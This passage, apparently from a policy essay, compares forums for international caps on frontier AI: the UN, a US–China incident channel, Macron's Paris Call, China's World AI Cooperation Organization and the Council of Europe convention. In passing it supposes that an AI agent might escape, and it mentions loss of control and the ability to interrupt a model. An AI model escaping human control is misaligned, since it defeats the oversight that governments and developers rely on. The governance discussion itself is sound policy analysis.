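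A simpler argument for the UN is that it is permanent. An exhausted host can abandon a summit series, as the Swiss decision to drop the leaders' meeting suggests, while the General Assembly meets every September regardless of who is interested. But a permanent forum also lets a reluctant government delay without appearing to refuse, as in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### The case for a small group

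The strongest argument for a small group is that very few parties have anything to limit. Even UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX. An agreement between those two countries would cover most of the problem, and nearly all other governments could add only encouragement.

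*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of AI research, with chip tracking to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. This is a serious gap, but every proposal for a cap shares it, including those that begin at the UN.

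Small groups also bargain faster. A group of *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairwise relationships to settle, which is one for two parties, 190 for twenty and 18,528 for the UN's 193 members. These counts exaggerate the difference, since UN members negotiate in blocs such as the Group of 77 and the European Union. But a bloc has to agree internally before it can make a concession. The 2025 resolution took seven months to negotiate even though it set no limits on anyone.

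A small group can also discuss secrets. Verifying a cap would require the United States and China to reveal where their large clusters are and something about what they do. Their militaries would resist telling each other, and would resist far more if 191 other delegations were listening.

A deal between the United States and China, however, could turn into a cartel, with a cap high enough to suit their own companies but low enough to stop anyone else from catching up. India and Brazil would have reason to suspect this even if it weren't true. A small group's speed also matters only if the group forms. The two countries could have agreed on a cap without the UN, but they haven't, so UN procedure can't be what is stopping them.

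### Four other places where limits might begin

#### The US–China channel

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue. Washington calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", while Beijing's statement calls it a dialogue on AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow.

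The new channel doesn't restrict anything, but it lets one government warn the other that an AI agent has escaped or that an attack on its networks was not deliberate, which might prevent a crisis. Its main value for limits would be practice, because officials who exchange incident reports have to agree on what an incident is, and they find out whether the other side tells the truth. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but the same governments had become willing to do both. The new channel is probably the most important of the four, despite being the least ambitious, because it includes the two parties that matter most for a cap.

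#### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and some by video. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the resulting declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists the research groups LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri as signatories. Two weeks later, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reports.

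The companies promised more than they had in most summit texts. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- Developers will publish the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their advanced models, and let qualified independent experts evaluate them.
- They will have a way to interrupt a model's operation.
- The signatories will publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in a shared public repository.
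- Evaluators will pay special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The shared repository would help anyone who later wanted to set a threshold, because outsiders could compare models that companies now describe in their own terms. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French Center for AI Safety complained that the text lacks enforcement. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué has no timetable or penalties.

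The Paris Call's bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The Call is still only a promise, and no law yet makes its principles a condition of market access. If the European Union adopted Macron's idea of setting that condition, companies would have a strong reason to comply wherever they are based.

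The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) don't see themselves as rivals to the UN. In the text on the Élysée's website, they credit the Seoul commitments, the September meeting of the Security Council and the Norwegian and Finnish appeal with laying the groundwork.

#### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed this body in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 at a conference in Shanghai, where China plans to put the headquarters. The agreement gives the body a better chance of lasting than a summit series, and it could appeal to governments that want technology without American conditions.

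But Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation, which is a different aim from restraining frontier developers. The United States has a counterpart. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" that favours growth, according to Brookings. If each power attracts partners by offering technology, neither has much reason to offer restraint as well, and a country could easily join both groups. The Chinese organisation might one day help bring China's partners into a cap that China had already accepted, but it can't be where the United States accepts one.

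#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, unlike the US–China channel and the Paris Call. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. Countries outside Europe can join, but China and India took no part in writing it.

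The convention is poorly suited to limiting frontier AI because its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention mostly does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes training runs. Governments could write a protocol on frontier models, but that would change the convention's purpose, and China would have little reason to join an agreement that European governments had designed around democracy.

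### Starting small and widening through the UN

The Center on International Cooperation saw governments working on three scales during the September meetings in New York: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China agreement on incidents, and the UN's processes, where these efforts "might eventually meet". A cap could follow that pattern, much as the superpowers agreed on the central rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other states bargained over the rest:

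1. The United States and China use their channel to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and then on how to measure the computation in a training run.
2. They settle a cap and a way to check it with the few governments that control the chip supply. Anything they can't check stays out.
3. They bring the draft to the UN while other countries can still change it, and negotiate access to computing power, exemptions and seats on the committee that revises the cap.
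4. The Assembly endorses the treaty and opens it to every state, with a separate arrangement for Taiwan.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If the powers arrive with a finished text, other governments will see a demand to obey rules they had no part in writing. If they arrive too early, the cap could become tied up with older disputes about development and technology. The powers would do best to settle the level of the cap and how to verify it first, and leave open the terms that matter most to other governments.

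The powers may, however, stop after the second step. Once they have restrained each other, they gain less from widening the agreement, and the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. Their strongest reason to continue would be self-interest. As dangerous models come to need fewer chips, an agreement among a handful of states would protect the powers less, and they would want laws in countries they had been able to ignore. A president who dislikes the UN might accept it as the place where other countries join an American deal.

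The opposite order, in which the UN sets a limit and then tries to bring in the major powers, has some merit for limits on misuse. A ban on designing pathogens would require little from the United States and China, but a good deal of work by police and prosecutors in every country. The General Assembly could start negotiating such a ban without waiting for a US-China deal, as it did with cybercrime.

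Several meetings in 2027 could help with the early steps. The Geneva summit takes place seven weeks after the second Dialogue, so governments could take common understandings on testing or incident reports from the Dialogue to the summit. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, wants the summit to draw on the UN's forums and the earlier summits, and says in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that the Swiss will do their best to bring them together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, according to Libnanews. The G20 is small enough for bargaining, yet it includes some of the countries most likely to call a US–China deal a cartel. It is probably a better place for a first discussion of a cap than the Dialogue or the Geneva summit, though American membership doesn't guarantee American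 consent.
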